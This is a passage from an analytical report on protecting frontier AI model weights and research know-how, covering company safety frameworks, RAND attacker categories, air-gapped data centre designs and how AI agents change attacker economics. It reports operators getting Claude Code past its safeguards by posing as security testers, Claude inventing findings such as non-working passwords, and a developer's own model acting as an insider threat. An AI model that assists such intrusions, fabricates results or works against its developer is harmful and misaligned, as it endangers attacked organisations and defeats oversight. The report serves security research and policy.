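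By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

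Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. For each of its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could become seriously dangerous, it refers to a RAND security level and explains the choice. Each RAND level comes with a category of attacker, so DeepMind identifies its attackers indirectly. For models that could speed up AI research, DeepMind worries that a thief could use one to build still more powerful models, which would make powerful AI harder for society to govern. DeepMind recommends the stronger security levels but does not promise to meet them.

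OpenAI describes the security measures for models of "High" capability in some detail and requires independent security audits for them. It does not say what would make that security sufficient, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 10 per cent on that point, the lowest score they reported. For models of "Critical" capability, it describes no security measures but commits to halting further development.

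Naver, a South Korean internet company, is at the weak end because its framework contains no security measures. Stelling and colleagues gave both Naver and xAI a score of zero for measures. xAI had written that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details.

| Framework | Attackers the security should stop | Attackers excluded | RAND's levels as the target | Trigger |
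|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Non-state attackers; for states, theft should be expensive | About ten non-state groups with state resources or backing | No | A model reaches ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights, untargeted state programmes | Targeted state programmes, about ten other groups, insiders with access to weights | No, but it lists RAND's report as guidance | Help for amateurs making weapons, or automation of junior AI research |
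| Anthropic, industry recommendations, July 2026 | From small teams up to the strongest states, depending on the model | Parties to a credible safety regime | Roughly level 4 at two thresholds | Three capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, as assessed in 2025 | Those that the chosen RAND level covers | Those above that level | Yes | Critical Capability Levels |
| OpenAI, as assessed in 2025 | No target stated | No target stated | No | High capability |
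| Naver, as assessed in 2025 | No security measures | None stated | No | None |

Stelling and colleagues separately scored the security goals that companies stated and the measures they described for reaching them, and some companies did much better on one than the other. Meta received 75 per cent for its goals, which include restricting access to a small number of experts, but 10 per cent for its measures. OpenAI received 10 per cent for its goal and 40 per cent for its measures. Amazon had the best score for measures, 74 per cent, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses.

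G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, received the highest score for its goal, 90 per cent. It wrote that its security should make theft highly unlikely for any malicious individual or organisation, including state-sponsored ones, which covers attackers whom Anthropic excluded. But RAND considers security against the strongest state operations unachievable at present, so G42 either made a promise it can't keep or did not mean to include those operations. The score measures how clearly G42 stated its goal, not whether it can reach it.

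Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that documents may not reflect practice. A company may have good security despite a vague framework, or may have failed to carry out an excellent one. This makes their finding on outside checks more important. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for having outsiders verify that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25 per cent for it.

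Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 per cent or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more capable. A list of attackers written in 2024 is a poor guide to security in 2026 if nobody has checked whether criminals can now do what only states could do then.

### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

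The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code also requires the developer to define a "security goal" that states which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, so it includes states only if the developer expects them to attack. The Code leaves the AI Office to decide whether a developer may cover some insiders but exclude those with access to the weights, as Anthropic did in its voluntary standard.

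California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that includes their practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every possible attacker, and developers do not have to say which ones their practices would stop. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks.

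Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so changing which attackers the policy plans for does not necessarily change what a regulator can enforce.

The laws also differ from some proposals on when a developer must report a theft. SB 53 treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state, only if it results in death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company as such an incident, along with any deliberate, malicious modification of them. The broader definition would be much more useful for learning who steals weights, because a spy who quietly takes a model may cause no visible injury for years, or ever.

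### A threat statement that the defender writes

These policies and laws share some features with the nuclear industry's design-basis threat. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists attackers, commits the company to protecting against them and calls for red teams to test that protection. The EU Code requires its signatories to make a similar statement. Anthropic credits biosafety for its levels and RAND for help with its security measures, so the similarity to nuclear regulation is not a documented borrowing.

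The nuclear regulator describes attackers by what they bring to an attack, whereas Anthropic's standard lists kinds of groups. A red team cannot easily play "an organised cybercrime group" without knowing how many people it has, how long they may spend and whether they have a zero-day exploit. RAND's definition of OC3 would supply most of these details. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, so its targets are easier to test in this respect, although it has made a weaker commitment to reach them.

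The company also usually writes its own threat statement, whereas in the nuclear industry the state writes it. AI companies have some justification, since in 2023 no regulator had the knowledge to write one, and Anthropic's list was more specific than anything a government had published for model weights. But Anthropic needed no regulator's permission to change the list in May 2025. The US nuclear regulator's rule-making is too slow for AI, but it lets outsiders object before the threat statement changes.

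Competitors can also affect the threat statement. Stelling and colleagues found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reserved the right to consider rivals' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. A nuclear operator can't reduce its security on the grounds that another plant has less, but Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

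### Who covers the excluded attackers

Attackers excluded from the ASL-3 standard still face whatever defences Anthropic has. Two-party control and limits on outgoing data apply to any thief. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 included an in-house security team with expertise in defending against advanced state hackers, and the company also committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. However, it does not promise that these defences will be enough against the excluded attackers, and there is no test by which anyone could judge them.

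Governments are the obvious candidates to cover the rest. US nuclear operators can leave enemies of the United States to the armed forces and security agencies, which were already responsible for defending the country's territory. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 assigns any public body to keep foreign intelligence services away from a private company's weights. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it still hoped for more government engagement, which it described as a long-term project.

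Protection is weakest against an employee who can access the weights and works for a foreign state. Anthropic's standard excludes this person both for having access and for being compromised by a state. An intelligence agency might detect the recruitment, but it can't see who copies files inside the company. Although the nuclear rules defer to the armed forces, they require a site to plan for attackers with knowledgeable, active help from inside.

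## 2025 to 2026: Designing for the top category and extending the scale to research know-how

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is designing AI data centres to withstand OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic was leaving the strongest state operations out of its security standard at the time. Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 on RAND's scale or moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4.

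The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt it now. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, this is urgent because developers on the current path will probably automate AI research before they reach level 5.

### A data centre for OC5

In March 2026 the group published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which uses RAND's definition of OC5 for its attacker. It is meant mainly for developers whose models can almost do AI research unaided. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues argue that such a model is worth more inside the company than on sale to the public. That removes the main obstacle to an air gap, because a developer that isn't serving customers can disconnect its systems from outside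 networks.

The design puts one closed network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet and holds most research work. It can span several buildings, including city offices, connected by links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves" inside the outer network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed.

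Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who controls the software still can't send the weights out quickly. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the limit. For example, making a two-terabyte file take at least a year to leave requires a limit of about 63 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens a second for the whole enclave, enough for about 320 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. To save capacity, the draft suggests deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

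The remaining measures come largely from government practice:

- **Buildings** follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for secret rooms. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Shielded racks around the weights must weaken stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power.
- **Staff** fall into five sensitivity levels. Every level fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and never alone.
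- **AI chips** must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

RAND's 2024 benchmark for level 5 fully isolated only the weights that were not in production use, while the Task Force's draft isolates the whole development network. The draft also aims to prevent sabotage and keep the systems running. Thiergart argued in 2025 that when two countries are close to automating AI research, each gains more from sabotaging the other. The cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a saboteur who alters training data, because the saboteur doesn't need to send anything out. The draft therefore holds all outside data in a separate area for screening, although it acknowledges that the best screening available is inadequate against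 sophisticated attackers.

### Lead time, cost and critics

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Chip makers, for example, have to build security features into a design before it goes to the factory, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for another generation. The draft's introduction sets a target date but no price. The draft is more open about the inconvenience. Weight Enclaves in different cities may not connect over a network, so training one model across several sites may be impossible. The draft speculates that staff might carry a day's worth of updates between sites on encrypted drives.

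They also admit that a private company may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents and may need government help. Another weakness is that the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings. The draft's acknowledgments include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a caution that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank that consulted 21 experts, instead recommends a standard that begins with current best practice and adds stricter stages later. This is compatible with designing for the top category, since minimum protections can be raised while the strictest ones are being prepared. NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart's design for the same session of a July 2026 workshop as a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and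 Innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* supports the Task Force's method of adding AI-specific requirements to an established government catalogue, but warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

A more basic disagreement is whether to start from an attacker at all. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) apply a method from safety engineering to protecting an AI data centre against a state. They first decide which losses the owner must prevent, then design the system around those constraints. They classify starting from the threat and selecting technical controls as tactics, a lower level of planning than strategy. The objection has some force against a design for OC5, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows everything an OC5 attacker can do. But an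 engineer can't work out how thick to make the walls from a list of losses alone, so the designer still has to assume an attacker at some point.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) claims that organisations can already build level 5 facilities with proven technology. RAND had judged level 5 out of reach in 2024, but the new facilities only run finished models. They don't have to support training or researchers' experiments, which cause much of the difficulty in the Task Force's design. They rely on strict partitions, mathematical proofs about the software and "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock level 5 data centres with frontier developers.

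Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to do more of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and support across all of them. In the version on the website of the think tank Institute for Progress, the White House would coordinate the programme for two to three years.

### Hardware that guards weights

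In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* published rankings by more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module", hardware built to hold weights safely, eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which secures data in protected areas of a processor while a program uses it, came fourth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective priorities, which included a library of security resources and plans for responding to incidents but no hardware projects.

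Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and two of them own shares in it. According to the agenda's disclosure, several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business. One of these, better specifications for testing by expert attackers, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to look for bias. Bias is less of a concern in the hardware rankings, because Irregular's stated business is testing and auditing.

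The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance. The Defense Science Board had relied on deterrence for its top two tiers, but RAND's 2024 study left it out. Its return suggests that people who work on the problem don't expect hardware alone to stop an OC5 operation.

### Why know-how cannot be locked up as one file

Even if a developer seals its weights in an enclave, its employees still know how it made them. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers such "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. The report cites evidence that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

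A thief can use a stolen model's weights immediately, but a stolen research insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the technique before it was published would have gained no finished model, but could have made each of its own later models much more useful.

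As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or recite them over the phone, but a research insight may fit into a few sentences. The same training method can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it, so protecting one copy leaves the others exposed. Short ideas can also be valuable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea, and experts told RAND that something like it could leak through an overheard call or a chat at a party. RAND could require as early as level 2 that no copy of the weights ever sit on a laptop, but no such rule can apply to what a researcher remembers.

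### Forty-four attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, half of them remotely. They sorted 44 attack vectors into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, such as bribery and planted employees
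- gaining access to data or networks, including by surveillance
- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks

They mark six vectors as new. Five concern people and what they reveal: surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out in conversation, and former employees. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later collects or leaks insights.

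RAND's new list has six more vectors than the 38 in its 2024 report. RAND must have changed other entries too, because distillation and deliberate backdoors in access control, both on the 2024 list, have no entries of their own on the new one.

The scores aren't directly comparable either. In 2024 each score represented a range of probabilities. For insights, each expert gave a yes-or-no judgement, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. A 5 in the new study therefore probably means that nearly all the experts thought an attack feasible, not that it had more than an 80 per cent chance of success.

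The experts rated several attacks as feasible for every category of attacker, including OC1 amateurs. These included attacks through exposed passwords, faulty security settings, social engineering, former employees and compromised software packages. Such attacks succeed mainly because the defender makes a mistake. The experts judged tampering with hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers.

### Five levels of protection for know-how

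RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) match the attacker categories one to one and add to the protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1 | Private test copies of AI systems, monitoring of key computers |
| ISL2 | OC2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
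| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal compartments with code words, behavioural monitoring, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | OC4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, acoustic and radio shielding, limits on travel and remote work, false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | OC5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments; cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

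The main change from 2024 is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no single person has all of it. It is the best defence against a planted employee, who would get only one part. It also hinders research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND therefore lets a developer choose separate security levels, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

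Thiergart argued in 2025 that the heavy compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought that government clearances took too long, that developers depended on many foreign engineers, and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre. Her group's standard reflects these concerns by using private vetting and a network that reaches city offices. Yet the standard lists AI research among the assets it protects against OC5, and RAND thinks stopping OC5 may require cleared staff and on-site housing. Either RAND or the standard must therefore be wrong about the attacker or about what it takes to stop it.

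RAND's own experts were similarly divided. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. The experts generally agreed that strict security was both necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about which secrets justify the expense.

RAND changed the defences considerably but kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5, which fit some attackers better than others. The definitions rank operations by people, time and money, but an insight can leak with almost none of these. An amateur who overhears the right conversation may do as well as an intelligence service. The definitions also cover only the theft, but a new training method is of little direct use to a thief without computing power, data and engineers. RAND discusses this limit, but its attacker categories don't account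 for it.

### Who could misuse a published model

Open-weight developers have no theft to prevent, but before they publish a model they need to know who could cause harm with it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August, proposes describing such people by six separate attributes:

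- technical skill with AI
- knowledge of the harmful field, such as microbiology
- organisation
- infrastructure
- money
- time

Infrastructure has four grades and the others have five, which allows 12,500 combinations.

Zhang began with developers' safety policies, which often describe attackers only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Magic, an AI company, was unusually specific, describing a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe the people who might misuse their models for weapons or hacking. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published safety policies.

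The six attributes draw mainly on RAND's operational capacity categories, a separate RAND study of AI and biology, an American analysis of deterring weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's model of the stages of a cyber attack. RAND's categories supplied organisation, money and time, and the weapons analysis supplied knowledge of the field. The grades of technical skill are based on STIX, whose committee had borrowed from the Defense Science Board's 2013 tiers, so those tiers also influenced Zhang slightly, independently of RAND.

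One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The closest RAND category depends on which of the graduate's attributes one considers.

| Attribute | The graduate in Zhang's example | Nearest RAND category |
|---|---|---|
| People | One | OC1 or OC2 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | OC1 |
| Time | One to six months | OC3 |
| Infrastructure | University laboratory | None, because RAND considers infrastructure for hacking and spying |
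| Knowledge of the field | Graduate-level microbiology | None |

A developer that rated this person OC1 would test whether its model helps a beginner. Zhang suggests testing instead whether the model helps a trained biologist plan, since the graduate already has most of the knowledge. Rating such a person on a single scale does less harm when the danger is theft, because a thief who lacks one skill can often hire someone who has it, and copying a file takes no knowledge of biology.

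Zhang also based the money grades on records of what attackers had spent, while RAND relied on expert judgement. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The sect's spending exceeds RAND's ceiling for a standard state operation, but RAND would still not call it a state, so the amount an attacker can spend doesn't reliably show who it is.

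The six attributes don't rank attackers overall, so a developer can't use them to decide whether one model needs stronger protection than another. The scales for people, money and time also end at or near the limits of an OC4 operation, so an OC5 operation would look almost the same. Applying the grades also takes care. Zhang describes the graduate as having little experience beyond consumer AI tools but assigns the grade for someone who runs their own models.

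### General or convenient

The argument that RAND's scale is general is based on its definitions, which describe a team, a budget and a head start but don't mention weights. RAND also reused the categories after the experts on know-how had a chance to question them, which is mild evidence that the experts found nothing badly wrong.

The reports that use the scale provide less independent support for it than their number suggests, because many of the same people wrote them. Nevo is an author of the 2024 study, the insights report, the sprint proposal and the field-wide agenda. Henry Alexander Bradley, another author of the insights report, also worked on the 2024 study, and the insights team used only that study's framework. The Task Force is a separate organisation, but it took its attacker directly from RAND. It also applies OC5 to sabotage, which RAND's 2024 feasibility scores do not cover.

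A general scale would separate strong attackers from weak ones about as well for a new asset as for the old one. RAND's categories probably do this for break-ins, hardware tampering and planted employees, which take money and patience whatever the secret is. They work poorly for careless talk and exposed passwords, and they leave out much of what matters about who could misuse a public model. Using them for more than weight theft is therefore mostly a convenience, though a useful one, because a developer can plan for the same adversary across its weights and its research. The developer still has to estimate separately how likely that adversary is to succeed against each.

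## 2025 to 2026: Whether categories priced in human labour hold when AI does the attacking

RAND's categories, OC1 to OC5, classify operations by the people, months and dollars they use. These measures are a good guide to an attacker's abilities only while skill, time and money rise together, as they mostly did when people did all the work. Good hackers take years to train and expect high wages, so an operation that needed more skill usually cost more too. One that needed several kinds of skill took a team working for months. A defender who knew how much skill, time or money an operation took could make a fair guess at the other two.

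AI agents can separate an attacker's skill from their budget and headcount. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Anyone who can pay for the model's tokens can use its skills, and one person can run many agents at once, day and night. An attacker with a hobbyist's budget and headcount may therefore have the skills of a professional team.

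RAND warned in 2024 that its scores described what was feasible at the time and that some might change substantially. But most of the later evidence about agents concerns finding zero-days and expanding access inside a network, neither of which was among the seven attack vectors RAND expected to change fastest.

### A campaign with few people in it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

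People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attacking and the choice of which data to keep. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If human time had been the group's limit, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations.

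Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and the percentage is its own estimate. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group was also well resourced and state-backed. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can save a strong attacker labour, but weaker evidence that it can give an unskilled attacker new skills. Anthropic inferred the latter partly from the group's reliance on freely available hacking tools.

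*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference more directly. In an earlier RAND study, novices and technically trained people had eight hours to work on a set of hacking puzzles with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder puzzles. The researchers later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each puzzle in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, though nobody was defending the systems it attacked.

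Anthropic published another account of misuse in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company found that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to carry out large portions of their attacks, often with humans overseeing. CyberScoop interpreted the account as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. In one of the operations, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits. However, the account covers only the cases that Anthropic noticed, and skill is only one of the advantages that RAND's definitions attribute to states.

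### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

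A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had not solved that range.

Both networks were easy targets. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

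Other assessments from the first half of 2026 were also cautious. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March that attacks by AI models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In tests for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents exploited real flaws and got past some defensive software, but their results varied greatly between runs and they left warning signs on defended networks.

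AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate office, administration and research networks and software that blocks attacks automatically. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In results AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

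Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds similar evidence from a separate test of attacks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30 per cent of the medium ones, up from 15 per cent.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats about Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. No person or AI was responding to intrusions. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a login. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that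 the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

Nobody has yet shown whether a good security team would catch such an agent. A noisy attack helps defenders only if their systems detect it. When AISI used agents to look for flaws in its own platform, one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity.

### Twenty hours and $168

"The Last Ones" takes an expert 20 hours, or two and a half working days, which fits within the several days that RAND allows an OC1 attacker. But an OC1 attacker is one person with limited professional expertise, who without AI would have had enough time but not enough skill, and an agent can now supply that skill.

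| | OC1's limits | Human expert on "The Last Ones" | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Limited professional expertise | Expert | Supplied by the model |
| Time | Several days | 20 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Money | $1,000 | No estimate | $168 |

The OC1 budget would pay for five such runs. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, so the same budget would pay for two.

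AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on the cyber range "The Last Ones" at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of these models matched Mythos Preview, and the comparison does not include its cost, so the cost of a successful run on this range is uncertain.

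An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, five with a 30 per cent chance each give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), and two with a 60 per cent chance each give 84 per cent. Either figure would receive the top score on RAND's scale. In a real company, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed, so results from a simulated network don't translate directly into scores in RAND's table.

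An amateur also can't buy what AISI tested, because the public versions of these models have safeguards against cyber attacks. Open-weight models are easier to misuse, and AISI found them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Haigh expects them to reach the Astra models' level of hacking ability during 2027. An attacker who stole the weights of a frontier model would not have to wait, and could use the stolen model as cheap, skilled labour for the next theft.

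### Defenders have the same tools

Owners can use the same AI models as thieves to find flaws in their systems, and may be able to fix them first. CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used frontier models to scan more than 130 of its products. The company then published 26 entries in the public register of software flaws, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. When AISI searched its own platform, every model it used found something worth fixing. AI developers are better placed than most companies to do this because they can use their best models on their own systems before anyone else has access to them.

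Once a flaw is found, however, someone still has to write the fix and install it on every affected machine, and the NCSC now advises organisations to do so within hours, not days. The benefit to defenders is also hard to measure. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attack leave it out, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that simulated environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

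RAND's scores are for a target with only basic security. A company like that is likely to be slow to fix its flaws, so the scores for hacking would probably rise even if the best-defended companies became safer.

### What an attacker still cannot rent

AI helps less with the parts of an operation that take place away from a keyboard. Most of the attack vectors that RAND considers feasible only for states depend on people, buildings or force. They include planting an employee, getting past guards and locks, and tampering with secure hardware. An agent can help write a job application, but a person still has to pass vetting and earn colleagues' trust, unless the company hires people it never meets. A model can't protect hackers from arrest, as a government can, or supply access that an intelligence service has spent decades building.

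AI has therefore probably narrowed the gaps between amateurs, professionals and criminal syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states. A syndicate with good AI agents might hack as well as an OC4 team, but without its spies or legal cover. Higher tiers would still have all the capabilities of lower ones, because states can use AI agents too.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a developer's own model, working inside the company with access to its systems, may also act as an insider. The older scales do not include this threat.

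### Recalibrating the scale

A hobbyist who spends $500 on tokens is still in OC1 if the categories describe what an attacker brings to an operation, and RAND would then have to raise the OC1 scores. If the categories instead describe how capable the operation is, the hobbyist belongs in OC2 or OC3. The scores could then stay as they are, but the higher categories would contain many more attackers. RAND's definitions support both readings, because they list resources but also use them as a benchmark for operations of comparable capability.

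The first reading is easier to apply, because outsiders can estimate an attacker's budget more easily than its ability. It would also change the defences RAND asks for, because RAND starts requiring protection against a vector at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. RAND gave amateurs a 1 for finding and exploiting a zero-day. If agents raised that score to 2, protection against zero-days would have to begin at level 1 instead of level 2. A company that had taken every measure RAND listed for level 3 in 2024 might no longer be able to stop OC3 attackers, even though its defences had not weakened.

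RAND could keep the definitions and repeat the scoring regularly. Haigh advises organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and RAND's scores are from 2024. Each new scoring would have to specify which models the attacker can use, because an open-weight model, a commercial service with safeguards and an unguarded frontier model offer very different help. RAND could limit this work to the 15 vectors in its four categories of ordinary hacking. Scoring those for five types of attacker and three types of model would take 225 estimates instead of the current 75.

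New scores alone would not fix the headcounts in RAND's definitions. RAND allows an OC3 operation ten people and $1 million, but at $168 a run, that money would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy. The ten-person limit is therefore a poor measure of what such an operation could do. A revised definition could set one budget for human and AI labour, and list spies, physical access and legal cover separately.

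Categories could instead refer to performance in tests. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to score whole operations, which would be closer to what RAND's categories describe than scores for single tasks. The tests would need live defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that defenders make a test much more expensive and its result dependent on their skill. Tests also go out of date quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

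## Whether the categories fit states that plan over decades

Cheaper attacks let an attacker try more often, which RAND's categories do not account for. The categories take some account of time, since an OC5 operation can last years and draw on infrastructure and access that a state has spent decades building, but each category rates a single operation. A state that wants to lead the world in AI for the next thirty years can run an OC5 operation, fail, and run another when a better opening appears. It can recruit students now in the hope that a few will one day work for an AI company, and it can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a criminal gang.

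The definitions also leave out motive, which leads a state to try again. The feasibility scores count only an attacker's willingness to carry out one particular attack, so a defender cannot use them to judge whether the same state will still be trying in ten years. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success but does not calculate by how much.

### How small chances add up

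If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

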